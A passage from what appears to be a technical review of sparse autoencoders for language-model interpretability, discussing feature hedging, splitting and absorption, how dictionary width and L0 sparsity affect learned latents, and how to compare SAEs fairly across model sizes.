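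Hedging affects dictionaries that are too narrow. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an SAE with a single latent on two perpendicular features of length one. The parent feature occurred on 25% of inputs and the child feature on a fifth of those, never alone. Ignoring the bias terms, the best single direction is the leading eigenvector of the matrix of average products

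$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 0.05 \\ 0.05 & 0.05 \end{pmatrix},$$

which contains 0.24 units of the child for each unit of the parent. The trained latent had a ratio of about a quarter. A stronger L1 penalty doesn't prevent this, because the child occurs only with the parent and mixing it in doesn't make the latent fire more often. A second latent does remove the need to mix the features. But since the two form a hierarchy, the sparsity penalty then produces absorption, so widening the dictionary replaces one fault with another. If the features are only correlated, an SAE with enough latents learns both correctly.

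To measure hedging in a language model, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE, then trained both it and a copy without the extra latents on another 250 million tokens. They measured how far the old decoder directions had moved along the new ones, beyond what they would expect from random directions. On Gemma 2 2B, the movement was much larger at widths of 4,096 and below than at greater widths, but it never reached zero, even at 65,536 latents. Part of the decline may come from the design, because adding 64 latents enlarges an SAE of width 128 by half and one of width 65,536 by only 0.1%. Still, a latent can keep its apparent meaning from one width to the next while its direction shifts.

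### How much of a wider dictionary is new

In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum and colleagues trained middle-layer SAEs at six widths from 16K to 512K, using the same set of sparsity penalties for each width. At a given L0, wider SAEs had a lower delta loss. For layer 20 of the 9B model, the researchers also recorded how often each latent fired over 20,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, using SAEs with an L0 of about 50. Most latents fired less often in wider SAEs, although a cluster of very frequent latents remained.

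At a fixed L0, the average firing frequency has to fall as the width grows, here from 0.31% of tokens to 0.01%, even if every additional latent represents a new feature. The fall therefore doesn't by itself show splitting. Distinguishing splitting from new features requires looking at what individual latents contribute.

SAE stitching adds a latent from a wider SAE to a narrower one and measures the change in reconstruction error. Bussmann, Leask and three co-authors first described the method in a forum post in July 2024, and Leask and colleagues later applied it to eight SAEs on GPT-2 Small, with widths from 768 to 98,304. If the error falls, the latent carries information that the narrower SAE lacked, and it is called a novel latent. If the error rises, the narrower SAE already covered that information and the reconstruction now includes it twice, so the latent is called a reconstruction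 latent. Testing every latent in every combination would take too long, so the researchers classify latents by whether their highest cosine similarity to any latent in the narrower SAE exceeds 0.7.

Of the 1,536 latents in the wider SAE, 657 (43%) fell below this similarity cutoff against the SAE of width 768 and so count as novel. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts in the narrower SAE have a similarity of only about 0.3. Adding all the novel latents to the narrower SAE cut its error by almost 10%. The wider SAE's error is 18% lower, so the novel latents account for roughly half of the improvement. The rest came from replacing groups of latents in the narrower SAE with their counterparts in the wider one. These swaps almost always lowered L0, as one would expect if the wider SAE represents the same information with more specific latents.

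The gains from width shrink but don't stop:

| Width of GPT-2 Small SAE | Expansion factor | L0 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 1 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| 1,536 | 2 | 39.5 | 2.22 |
| 6,144 | 8 | 43.8 | 1.63 |
| 24,576 | 32 | 42.9 | 1.33 |
| 49,152 | 64 | 42.4 | 1.21 |
| 98,304 | 128 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

Stitching also worked on *Gemma Scope* SAEs with 16K and 32K latents, but the researchers had to lower the cutoff from 0.7 to 0.4. The number of novel latents therefore depends on a cutoff they chose separately for each model. With the GPT-2 cutoff of 0.7, many more Gemma latents would have counted as novel.

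Some reconstruction latents each resembled several latents in the narrower SAE, which suggested that they were combinations. To test this, Leask and colleagues trained another SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of one of their GPT-2 SAEs, treating each direction as an activation. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, of which about four were active for each direction. It decomposed the latent for Albert Einstein into science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with E. Given only descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five in 73% of 1,000 cases, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-SAE's latents also resembled those of an SAE of similar width that the researchers had trained directly on GPT-2's activations.

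This is good evidence that wide dictionaries contain many combinations of things that narrow ones represent separately. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. The remaining 45% may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German-speaking scientists. A direction can also share components with its neighbours even if the model uses it as a single unit.

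### Families of features without a fixed number of parts

Coloured shapes come in a fixed number of combinations, but other properties vary along a curve. The days of the week in GPT-2, an example Leask and colleagues mention, form a circle in the activations. An SAE can cover a circle with four broad latents, or with eight or 24 narrower ones, and nothing about the circle makes any one of these numbers correct.

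Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worked out how such curved families could use up a dictionary. In their model, feature $i$ occurs with probability $p_i$ and receives $n_i$ latents, which leave a loss of $L_i(n_i)$ whenever it occurs. Training an SAE of width $N$ then amounts to dividing up the latents:

$$\min_{n_1, n_2, \ldots} \; \sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = N.$$

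A feature that is either on or off needs one latent, and a second one adds nothing. If all features are of this kind, a dictionary of width $N$ finds the $N$ most frequent ones, and a wider dictionary finds the same ones plus the next most frequent. For a curved family of features, however, each additional latent reduces the loss a little more.

Two exponents determine what happens. Let feature frequencies fall with their rank as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and let the loss on each family fall as $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features found grows in proportion to the width. If $\beta$ is smaller, it grows only as

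$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}.$$

For example, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a dictionary of 1M latents would find only about 21 times as many features as one of 16K, despite having 64 times as many latents. Michaud and colleagues also simulated a case in which only the most frequent feature was curved and all the others were on or off. When $\beta$ was far below $\alpha$, a dictionary of 100 million latents found just 3 million features, because nearly all the other latents went to the curved feature.

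Nobody knows the two exponents for real features, so whether this happens in language models is an open question. The same researchers trained small SAEs on artificial shapes and found that the SAEs could use dozens of latents on some shapes, such as the circle, and thousands on others. But when the points on a shape also varied in distance from the origin, adding latents soon stopped helping. Real features may well vary in strength in this way, and if so, curved families would take up few latents.

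### Whether any width is privileged

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no unit breaks down into smaller ones. Their narrow SAEs were incomplete and their wide ones contained units that combined smaller ones, so they conclude that no single width yields a canonical set. They recommend trying several widths for each task, and their tests support this. When they classified text using the best single latent, the effect of width varied with the dataset. When they tried to remove one concept without disturbing others, wider SAEs generally did worse, though not with every increase in width.

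The experiments don't rule out that some widths are better founded than others, because they varied width while holding the sparsity penalty fixed. L0 stayed between 35 and 44 as the width grew by a factor of 128. In the coloured-shapes example, specific latents have an advantage only when the number of active latents is restricted. The combinations in the widest GPT-2 dictionaries may therefore come from a low L0 together with large width. Separating the effects of width and L0 would require retraining the wide SAEs with more active latents.

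Splitting is compatible with opposite views of what a model's features are. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an idealised set of "true features", which narrower dictionaries summarise. On this view, the most specific latents are closest to the true features. Another view is that the general properties are the real features and the specific latents are by-products of the pressure for sparsity. A later update in the Transformer Circuits Thread reported no clear evidence that the latents found so far were the true features or a complete set, and noted that splitting makes this less surprising.

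In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) defend the idea of a fixed underlying set of features. They assume that each activation is a sparse sum of atomic features, and prove that under certain conditions an SAE with suitable sparsity recovers the most frequent ones. Under those conditions, a wider SAE recovers the same features plus some less frequent ones. The guarantee is weak, because if frequencies fall as $i^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha$ above 1, the number of features guaranteed at width $m$ grows only as $m^{1-1/\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 2$, quadrupling the width only doubles that number. SAEs trained on simulated data recovered far more features than the theorem guarantees.

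The theory was tested on two models that turn a whole text into one vector, using SAEs of nine widths from 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a counterpart in every wider SAE with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. When latents were matched by the correlation between their activations instead, the share was 60% for one model and 66% for the other.

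These figures are compatible with the stitching results. Peng and colleagues asked how many latents of a narrow dictionary reappear in wider ones, while the 43% figure for GPT-2 is the share of a wider dictionary's latents that have no counterpart in a narrower one. A wider dictionary can contain most of a narrower one's latents and still add many new ones. Latents that match in direction may also fire on different cases, because absorption can stop a latent from firing on some cases without changing its direction.

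The theory makes a more surprising prediction, that a general latent can disappear through splitting as the SAE gets wider and then return at a larger width. Suppose a model represents "pet", "dog" and "cat", and "pet" is present whenever either animal is. If the SAE has one latent for this family, it fires on all pets. With two latents, the best arrangement is one for dogs and one for cats, each with the "pet" direction mixed in, and no latent fires on pets in general. With three, a general latent can exist alongside the specific ones. Peng and colleagues found this pattern in words that start with "a". The best general latent fired on 96% of words starting with "ab" at a width of 512, only 24% at 2,048, and 95% at 131,072.

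These SAEs differed in $k$ as well as width, however. The two narrower ones had $k = 32$ and the widest had $k = 128$. When all three had $k = 128$, the dip disappeared. Greater width caused the general latent to split when $k$ was low, but not when more latents could be active. This supports the suspicion about the GPT-2 results and suggests that some of the apparent effect of width is due to sparsity. The evidence does not yet cover activations inside a language model, which the paper names as a natural next step. Even in these experiments, about 30% of the directions at 4,096 latents did not persist.

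### Training methods that reduce splitting

Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann and co-authors proposed in 2025, train several nested dictionaries at once. If the chosen sizes are $m_1 < m_2 < \cdots < m_n$, the reconstruction part of the loss is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} \lVert x - \hat{x}_{m_j} \rVert_2^2,$$

where $\hat{x}_{m_j}$ uses only the first $m_j$ latents. The smallest dictionary must rebuild the activation without help from the later latents, so general latents have to appear near the start. A later, more specific latent can't easily replace a general one, because the smallest dictionary would then have a gap.

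Jin and colleagues compared several SAE types with 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 2B. Their Matryoshka SAEs, with inner dictionaries of 2,048, 8,192, 16,384 and 32,768 latents, had the lowest rates of splitting and absorption but reconstructed the activations less well than the others. Chanin and colleagues describe another drawback in *Feature Hedging*. The inner dictionaries are narrow SAEs, which mix correlated features. Adjusting the weight of each term in the loss gave a better balance between absorption and mixing, but both problems remained.

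Matryoshka training doesn't remove the dependence on width. The researcher has to choose several widths, and the size of each inner dictionary influences how general its latents are. If two models have different numbers of features, the first 2,048 latents may represent broad topics in one and somewhat narrower topics in the other. Such a mismatch is easier to notice with Matryoshka training, because one run gives the researcher several levels of detail.

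*C2R* keeps a single dictionary and adds a penalty computed over a whole batch of tokens. For each latent, the method finds the latent with the most similar direction, adds the L2 norms of the two latents' activations over the batch, and multiplies the sum by the squared similarity. Suppose a concept occurs on 200 tokens with a strength of 1. If one latent handles all of them, its activations have a norm of $\sqrt{200}$, or about 14. If two latents handle 100 tokens each, their norms add up to 20. The usual sparsity penalties don't distinguish these cases, because in both cases one latent is active on each token.

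Jin and colleagues found that SAEs trained with this penalty showed less splitting and absorption than ordinary BatchTopK SAEs and reconstructed equally well. Absorption was also lower on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B. Their proof that the penalty discourages splitting depends on a condition that held for 88% of the 4,555 pairs of latents they checked. The main experiments used only one width, so they don't show whether the penalty would make latents at 16K and 64K correspond better. The penalty's strength is also another setting to choose. Jin and colleagues used the largest value that left reconstruction on Gemma 2 2B intact, and the best value for a model of another size could differ.

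### Two models at the same width

If two models' dictionaries start splitting features at different widths, dictionaries of the same width can differ in how finely they divide features. Suppose that a small model has 10,000 features frequent enough for its dictionary to give each one a latent before splitting any, and that a larger model has 20,000. With 16K latents, the small model's dictionary has more than 6,000 left for splitting, while the larger model's is about 3,600 short. A researcher looking for base64 latents might find three in the small model and one in the large model, and conclude that the small model makes finer distinctions. At 64K latents, the larger model's dictionary could also split features, and the difference could vanish or reverse.

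As the previous section explained, equal expansion factors aren't a reliable fix for feature splitting. Shi and colleagues note that an SAE can score well while splitting one feature into several latents, so quality scores may not reveal the problem.

The mismatch also affects studies that search each model for the single best latent on a topic. In the dictionary that has split further, the best latent covers fewer cases, and absorption may have removed some of those. The model with that dictionary would then appear to represent the topic less clearly, even if simple classifiers trained on each model's activations did equally well.

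The experiments on stitching, absorption and hedging don't show how feature splitting changes with model size, because they used models from different families, such as GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, and did not compare two sizes from the same family. *Gemma Scope* makes such a comparison possible by providing SAEs at several widths for both the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2. Using SAEs with similar L0, a researcher could record how many cases of a given concept the best latent catches at each width, and how many latents it takes to match a classifier. If the 9B curves resemble the 2B curves but reach each stage at a greater width, a difference between the models at 16K mainly reflects how far each dictionary has split. A difference that remains at the same stage of splitting is better evidence about the models themselves.

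## Sparsity: whether each model has its own correct number of active latents

Comparing two sizes of Gemma 2 at a similar L0 is fair only if the same L0 suits both models. Researchers disagree about whether any particular L0 suits a model. Some treat L0 like the quality setting of a compressed image, where a lower value gives a shorter description but a larger error, and the user chooses the balance. Others hold that each layer of a model has some average number of features active per token, and that an SAE trained at a different L0 learns the wrong directions.

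### L0 as a free choice

Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs with a range of L1 penalties and plotted the unexplained variance against the number of active latents (L0). The curves were smooth, with no "bump" or "knee". If every activation were a sum of about 50 features, one might expect the unexplained variance to fall steeply up to an L0 of 50 and then level off. The researchers took the smooth curves as some evidence that there is no single correct sparse decomposition, but added that confirming this would take many more experiments.

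If no L0 is correct, it makes sense to choose one for the task at hand. *AudioSAE* (2026), a study of audio models, compares $k$ from 25 to 200 and chooses 50 as the best compromise between error, sparsity and memory. *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment* (2026) uses latents to correct for differences between texts when estimating a causal effect. With 128 latents, a lower $k$ generally made the estimates more accurate, but a higher $k$ made their confidence intervals more reliable. The paper advises users to set $k$ according to the metric that matters most to them. Gao and colleagues also trade sparsity against error, and they fit a smooth law to the relationship, which the next section covers.

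For someone comparing models, this view makes L0 a setting to hold equal, like the text on which the SAEs run.

### A toy model with a known answer

The forum post *The sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion* states the opposing view most strongly, arguing that the only valid L0 is the true L0 of the underlying data, meaning the average number of features active at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) make the full case in *Sparse but Wrong*. They generated artificial activations from features they had chosen, so they knew both the correct directions and the true L0.

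Their smallest example has five perpendicular features, each active on 40% of inputs, for a true L0 of 2. The first feature is positively correlated with the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five exactly. The researchers then started another SAE from the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8, which is possible because BatchTopK fixes only the average number of active latents per input. The latents for the other four features each picked up some of the first feature's direction. When the correlation was negative, they picked up a negative amount of it, and when there was no correlation, they picked up none. In a language model, a latent for French poetry might contain a negative amount of the "Harry Potter" direction because the two rarely occur together.

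The main toy model has 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations between them and a true L0 of 11. The SAE trained at an L0 of 11 recovered every feature. At an L0 of 5, every latent mixed features, and the latents for frequent features were the worst. At an L0 of 18, the SAE also mixed features, but many latents were still correct.

Training at an L0 of 5 produced the wrong dictionary because that dictionary had a lower reconstruction error than the correct one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built an SAE from the true feature directions, limited it to an L0 of 5 and ran it on 100,000 samples. Its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE. A researcher who ranked the two by reconstruction at equal L0 would therefore reject the correct one.

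A two-feature example from their proof shows how this happens. Feature A occurs alone on 40% of inputs and together with feature B on another 40%, always with a strength of 1, and only one latent may be active. The correct dictionary has to leave out B whenever both occur, so its average error is 0.4. If the first latent instead points in a direction made of 0.6 parts A and 0.4 parts B, the error is 0.31 when A is alone and 0.08 when both are present, for an average of 0.15. In this case an SAE could reduce the error to zero by keeping one latent for A and pointing the other halfway between A and B, but then no latent would represent B.

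The general theorem covers any number of features. Suppose latent $i$ tilts slightly towards feature $j$, by an amount $\varepsilon$. This helps on inputs where latent $i$ fires and feature $j$ is present, but the limit on active latents excludes latent $j$. If these inputs occur with probability $P$ and the two features have strengths $m_i$ and $m_j$ on them, the expected error $E$ changes at the rate

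$$\left.\frac{dE}{d\varepsilon}\right|_{\varepsilon=0} = -2\,P\;\mathbb{E}[m_i m_j].$$

On all other inputs, the error changes in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$, which is negligible for a small tilt. A small tilt therefore always lowers the error, so training moves away from the correct dictionary even when it starts there.

The proof doesn't fully match the experiments. It assumes an SAE without bias terms, and because both strengths are positive, the formula predicts positive mixing for any two features that ever occur together in this way. In the experiments, uncorrelated features didn't mix and negatively correlated ones mixed negatively. This is probably because the trained SAEs had a decoder bias, which can supply the average contribution of whatever the SAE leaves out. Mixing could then help only by capturing departures from that average, which depend on the correlation.

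The theorem's condition holds whenever some input has more than $k$ active features. For SAEs with a strict TopK rule, such as those in *Qwen-Scope*, setting $k$ to the average number of active features doesn't prevent this, because many inputs have more than the average. A BatchTopK SAE can use more latents on those inputs, which is how the one in the toy model could be exactly right at 11. For strict TopK, the best $k$ may be higher than the true average. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect their results to carry over to TopK but didn't test this.

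Starting with L0 too low was also harder to correct during training than starting with it too high. When L0 began at 20 and was gradually lowered to 11, the SAE still learned the correct features. When L0 began at 2 and was raised to 11, many latents were still wrong at the end.

These results weaken the argument from the missing knee. An SAE learns a new dictionary at each L0, and below the true value it can partly compensate by mixing features, which would smooth the curve. However, the toy model also implies that the error should almost vanish once L0 reaches the true value, because nothing remains to reconstruct. The curves from real models show no such floor. A long tail of weak or rare features could explain this, but it would also make the "true L0" of a real model harder to define.

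### Finding the right L0 in a language model

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look for signs of mixing in the SAE itself. If many latents contain some of the same feature, their directions become more alike. The researchers therefore average the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of decoder directions. For an SAE with $h$ latents, whose directions are $d_1, \ldots, d_h$, the measure is

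$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{h(h-1)} \sum_{i<j} \lvert \cos(d_i, d_j) \rvert.$$

If the true features are perpendicular and two latents contain amounts $\gamma_i$ and $\gamma_j$ of a shared feature, their similarity is $\gamma_i\gamma_j$, so two latents that each contain 0.3 of it have a similarity of 0.09. In the toy model, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0 of 11. This remained roughly true when the researchers put the 50 features in only 40 dimensions, which made them overlap. JumpReLU SAEs gave a similar curve, and their L0 stayed close to 11 across a wide range of sparsity penalties without tuning.

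The researchers then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents at many values of L0 on Gemma 2 2B and on Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. As an independent check, they used a benchmark of more than 100 sparse probing tasks, which test how well a classifier can recognise a property of the text from a few latents. In both models, $c_{\text{dec}}$ rose sharply when L0 was low, and probing worked best at the "elbow" just above this rise.

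| Model and layer | Hidden size | L0 at the elbow | L0 as a share of hidden size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 5 | 2,304 | About 200 | 8.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 2,304 | 200 to 250 | 8.7% to 10.9% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, layer 7 | 2,048 | About 200 | 9.8% |

The agreement between the two measures is the best evidence that low L0 harms real SAEs, since probing doesn't depend on the geometry of the decoder. Neither measure gives a precise optimum, though. The Llama curve has a clear minimum, but the curve for layer 5 of Gemma is nearly flat over a long range above the elbow, where its lowest point lies. At layer 12, the minimum was near 200 for BatchTopK and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU. The differences in probing are also modest, as the plot of F1 score (which combines precision and recall) for that layer covers only about 0.78 to 0.84.

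A single L0 may not suit every latent, even within one SAE. The researchers projected layer 12 activations onto the decoder directions. More of the resulting values were close to zero at an L0 of 750 than at 200, which suggests less mixing, but a second group of values had become unusually large. The researchers suspect that 750 was too high for some latents and still too low for others. JumpReLU has a separate threshold for each latent, which may explain why it did much better than BatchTopK at high L0.

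Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude from these results that most SAEs in use have too low an L0. They collected the L0 values of public SAEs on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, and found that most were below 100. The evidence supports their conclusion for Gemma 2 2B. It is weaker for the other models in the collection, because the target L0 of 200 to 250 comes from one layer of one model. A model with a hidden size of 512 or 768 may well need a lower L0.

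### Assumptions and objections

The argument assumes that features are fixed, nearly perpendicular directions and that activations are sums of them. The circular and curved families in the previous section don't fit this description, and the number of active features is unclear for them. An SAE might describe a day of the week with one narrow latent or two broad ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they didn't study such cases.

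Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's later paper, *SynthSAEBench* (2026), complicates the idea of a correct L0. They built a larger artificial model with a true L0 of 34 and 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, whose structure includes correlations and hierarchies. They trained SAEs with 4,096 latents at L0 values from 15 to 45, and none came close to recovering the features. The best F1 score for detecting features with latents was about 0.88, compared with 0.97 for classifiers trained directly on the activations. As L0 rose, latents missed fewer occurrences of the features but fired more often when the features were absent. With this many features, choosing L0 again involves a trade-off, this time between two kinds of detection error.

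The researchers describe an L0 of 25 as a good setting for most of these SAEs, which is below the true value of 34. The width of the dictionary probably explains part of the gap. In *Sparse but Wrong*, they also trained SAEs with 25 latents on the model with 50 features. A narrow SAE does best to learn the most frequent features, so its target should be the average number of those that are active:

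$$L_0^*(w) = \sum_{i=1}^{w} p_i,$$

where $w$ is the width and $p_i$ is the share of inputs on which the $i$-th most frequent feature occurs. For 25 latents this was 7.6 instead of 11, and $c_{\text{dec}}$ was indeed lowest there. The latents were still somewhat mixed because of hedging.

The correct L0 therefore depends on both the model and the SAE's width. The values near 200 are for dictionaries with about 32,000 latents. If those dictionaries cover only part of what the models represent, the models have more than 200 features active on a typical token. Suites that use the same L0 targets at every width may also set L0 further below the correct value in their wider SAEs. That fits Peng and colleagues' finding that widening an SAE split a general latent only when $k$ was low.

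A reader of an earlier forum post, *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, asked what the goal should be if a model has a nearly unlimited number of features, each rarer than the last. The reply was that width and L0 are separate settings, because even with infinitely many features only a few need to be active on any input. By the formula above, a true L0 does exist if the $p_i$ add up to a finite number, but the reply omits that an SAE of limited width should aim for a lower L0.

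Other researchers object to using the same number of active latents for every text. Yao, Zhang and Du (2025), in *AdaptiveK*, trained a linear model to predict a text's complexity from the subject model's activations, and let the SAE use more latents on complex texts. On Pythia-160M, the number of active latents ranged from 103 for the simplest sample texts to 394 for the most complex. The researchers chose the minimum and maximum, so these numbers aren't estimates of a true L0. But if complex text activates more features, a model's average L0 depends on the text used to measure it, so comparisons between models need to use the same text. *SoftSAE* (2026) learns during training how many latents to use for each input.

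In *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025) try to derive the number of active latents from the activation. If the feature directions are perpendicular and have length one, the squared strengths of the active features must add up to the squared length of the activation. Their SAE therefore activates latents, strongest first, until the sum matches. On GPT-2, it reconstructed activations better than TopK and BatchTopK did at two of three layers.

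However, the length of an activation doesn't determine how many features it contains. A length of 10 could come from one feature of strength 10 or from 100 features of strength 1. The guarantee is also very loose. For $h$ latents whose directions overlap by at most $\varepsilon$, the possible relative error is about $\varepsilon(h-1)$. With the 12,288 latents used for GPT-2, the guarantee sets an upper limit on the feature strengths only if $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.00008, and overlaps in real dictionaries are thousands of times larger. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso add that the method has its own loss coefficient, which may affect L0, and that it seems to produce a much higher L0 than most people consider practical.

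The similarity measure has a weakness too. It detects features that have spread into many latents, but it can miss mixing between pairs. An SAE with 32,768 latents has about 537 million pairs. If every latent had a similarity of 0.5 with one other latent and zero with the rest, $c_{\text{dec}}$ would be only 0.000015, far below the average of about 0.017 for random directions in 2,304 dimensions. The researchers recommend the measure mainly for ruling out values that are clearly wrong, alongside tests such as probing.

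### Whether larger models have more features active at once

If larger models have more features active per token, a fixed L0 is further below the correct value in the larger model. Suppose the correct L0 is 100 for a small model and 200 for a large one, and a suite uses 50 for both. The small model's SAE has half the active latents it needs, and the large model's SAE has a quarter. The large model's latents will probably mix features more, and a researcher who scores how well each latent fits a single description may conclude that large models are harder to interpret.

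Having more features doesn't necessarily mean that more are active at once. A million additional features that each occur on one token in 100,000 would raise the average number active per token by only 10. Whether a larger model needs more active latents depends on whether it represents more about an ordinary token or mainly represents more rare things.

Deng, Tao and Benton (2023) made an early attempt to measure how many features are active at once in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*. They used sparse coding, which finds the feature strengths for each activation by optimisation instead of with a trained encoder. Counting the strengths above zero proved unreliable, so they used a different score. If the reconstruction is perfect, the score is the sum of the strengths divided by the largest one. Four features of equal strength give 4, while strengths of 1, 0.5 and 0.5 give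 2. An imperfect reconstruction adds a penalty. On artificial data, the score matched the true number of active features up to about 20 and then flattened out.

Deng and colleagues applied the method to the token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer) of several sizes of BERT, TinyStories and GPT models. The number of active features rose with the embedding size, but more slowly than the size did. The scores were within the range where the method had worked on artificial data, so the flattening probably doesn't explain the slower growth.

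This supports some increase with model size, but only in the embeddings. A token has the same embedding wherever it appears, so the embedding contains nothing about the surrounding text, while a middle layer may also represent the topic, the grammar and the likely next words. In four small BERT models, the researchers found that activations were sparsest in the first and last layers, so the trend in the embeddings may not hold in the middle layers. Their score also couldn't have measured values near 200, the level that *Sparse but Wrong* suggests for middle layers.

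The newer estimates don't settle whether the correct L0 grows with hidden size. Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B come from different families and have nearly the same hidden size, so their similar results fit a constant L0 and a proportional one equally well. A useful test would repeat the sweep on several sizes of one family, at the same relative depth and on the same text. It would also need more than one SAE width, because at a narrow width the correct L0 depends mostly on the frequent features, which small and large models may share.

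Without such a test, readers can easily mistake a difference in sparsity for an effect of model size. *Sparsification and Reconstruction from the Perspective of Representation Geometry* (2025) compares public SAEs for Pythia-70M, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, and finds better reconstruction for the larger models. The paper attributes this to sparsity, since the average latent fired more than 100 times as often in the Gemma SAE as in the Pythia one.

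### Three rules for setting L0

The simplest rule is to give every model the same L0. This keeps description length equal across models, which suits the view that L0 is a free choice. If there is a correct L0 and it grows with model size, the rule puts larger models at a disadvantage.

A second rule sets L0 in proportion to hidden size, and there is a geometric argument for it. In a space with $D$ dimensions, the overlap between two random directions has a variance of about $1/D$. If $k$ other features are active with a strength of 1, they add noise with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{k/D}$ to the readout of one feature. This is 0.16 for 50 features in 2,048 dimensions, 0.11 for 50 features in 4,096, and 0.16 again for 100 features in 4,096. A model with twice the hidden size can therefore keep twice as many features active with the same interference. Like the argument about width,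 this describes how much room a model has, not how much it uses, and the embedding results suggest that L0 grows more slowly than hidden size.

The table compares the two rules for models with hidden sizes of 2,048 and 4,096, assuming the smaller model's correct L0 is 100 and its SAE uses that value.

| Correct L0 in the larger model | Equal L0 (100) | L0 proportional to hidden size (200) |
|---|---|---|
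| 100 (no growth) | Correct | Twice the correct value |
| 141 (grows with the square root of hidden size) | 29% too low | 41% too high |
| 200 (grows with hidden size) | 50% too low | Correct |

If the correct value grows more slowly than hidden size, one rule sets L0 too low and the other sets it too high. A researcher can therefore run the comparison under both rules, and a difference between models that appears under both is less likely to come from L0. If the researcher can run only one, the toy-model results support the proportional rule, because too high an L0 left more latents intact than too low an L0 did. The proportional rule works only if the smaller model's L0 is about right. Starting from 20 and doubling it to 40 would probably leave both SAEs far too sparse.

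The third rule is to tune L0 separately for each model, by training SAEs at several values and choosing one near the elbow of $c_{\text{dec}}$ or the peak in probing performance. If a correct L0 exists, this is the fairest rule, because it compares each model at its best setting. It also takes the most compute. Six values of L0 for five model sizes require 30 SAEs for a single layer and width, and each additional width needs its own search. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried to adjust L0 automatically during training, which worked well in toy models but needed a lot of manual tuning in language models.

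The forum post about neutral hyperparameters describes a method that uses less compute. It trains one SAE on the sum of two errors, one at a low L0 and one at a high L0. In a toy model with 20 features and a true L0 of 5, the researchers used L0 values of 4 and 8. With 20 times as much weight on the error at 8, the SAE recovered every feature, although neither value was correct. If this also worked in language models, researchers would need only a rough range for the correct L0 at each model size.

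Even random directions overlap less in larger models, so a lower $c_{\text{dec}}$ in a larger model doesn't show that its latents are less mixed. Researchers should therefore compare the L0 at which each model's $c_{\text{dec}}$ curve bends and ignore the curves' heights. If they choose L0 by probing and then compare how well the models' latents support probing, they should use different tasks for the two steps.

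Because the curves can be flat, reporting results over a range of L0 values is also safer than reporting them at one chosen point. Suppose latents in a 9B model look more mixed than those in a 2B model at an L0 of 50. If the gap closes when the 9B model's SAE has an L0 of 100 or 200, the difference probably came from L0. If it persists over the whole flat part of both curves, sparsity is a much less likely explanation. The public suites allow only part of this check, since only the original *Gemma Scope* includes SAEs with an L0 well above 200.

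## Equal reconstruction error as the basis for comparison

A researcher can adjust width and L0 until each model's SAE reconstructs its activations equally well, rather than fixing either setting in advance. Suppose a small model's SAE has a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of 0.2 and a large model's SAE has an FVU of 0.4. A property that seems absent from the large model may then lie in the part of the activations that its SAE fails to reconstruct. Matching the error is meant to rule out this explanation.

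### Larger models need more latents

The usual starting point is a 2024 experiment by Gao and colleagues. They trained TopK SAEs with $k = 32$ on models of different sizes that share GPT-4's architecture and training setup, always at a layer five-sixths of the way through the model. The larger models needed more latents to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as the SAEs grew wider, so no fixed ratio of widths keeps the error equal between two models. For example, suppose the error falls as $n^{-0.20}$ for a small model and as $n^{-0.16}$ for a large one, where $n$ is the width. Halving the error then takes 32 times as many latents for the small model and 76 times as many for the large one.

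The experiment covers one model family, one value of $k$ and one relative depth. The survey *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025) relies on this experiment for the general rule that the number of latents must grow with model size.

*Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, 2026) also found higher reconstruction error in larger models when SAE width was the same. It trained SAEs with 32K latents on comparable middle layers of three Qwen3 models. The best FVU was 0.204 for the 1.7B model and 0.257 for the 8B model, with the 4B model in between. The paper used only one width for these models, so the results don't show how many more latents the 8B model would need to match the 1.7B model's FVU.

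The gap of 0.053 is also not much larger than differences within a single model. For Llama-3.1-8B, the same researchers found an FVU of 0.285 when they trained and tested an SAE on Python code, and 0.333 when they used mathematical text. Matching error across models therefore requires measuring it on the same kind of text.

### Many settings give the same error

Gao and colleagues also fitted a formula for how the error of their GPT-4 SAEs depends on width and sparsity together:

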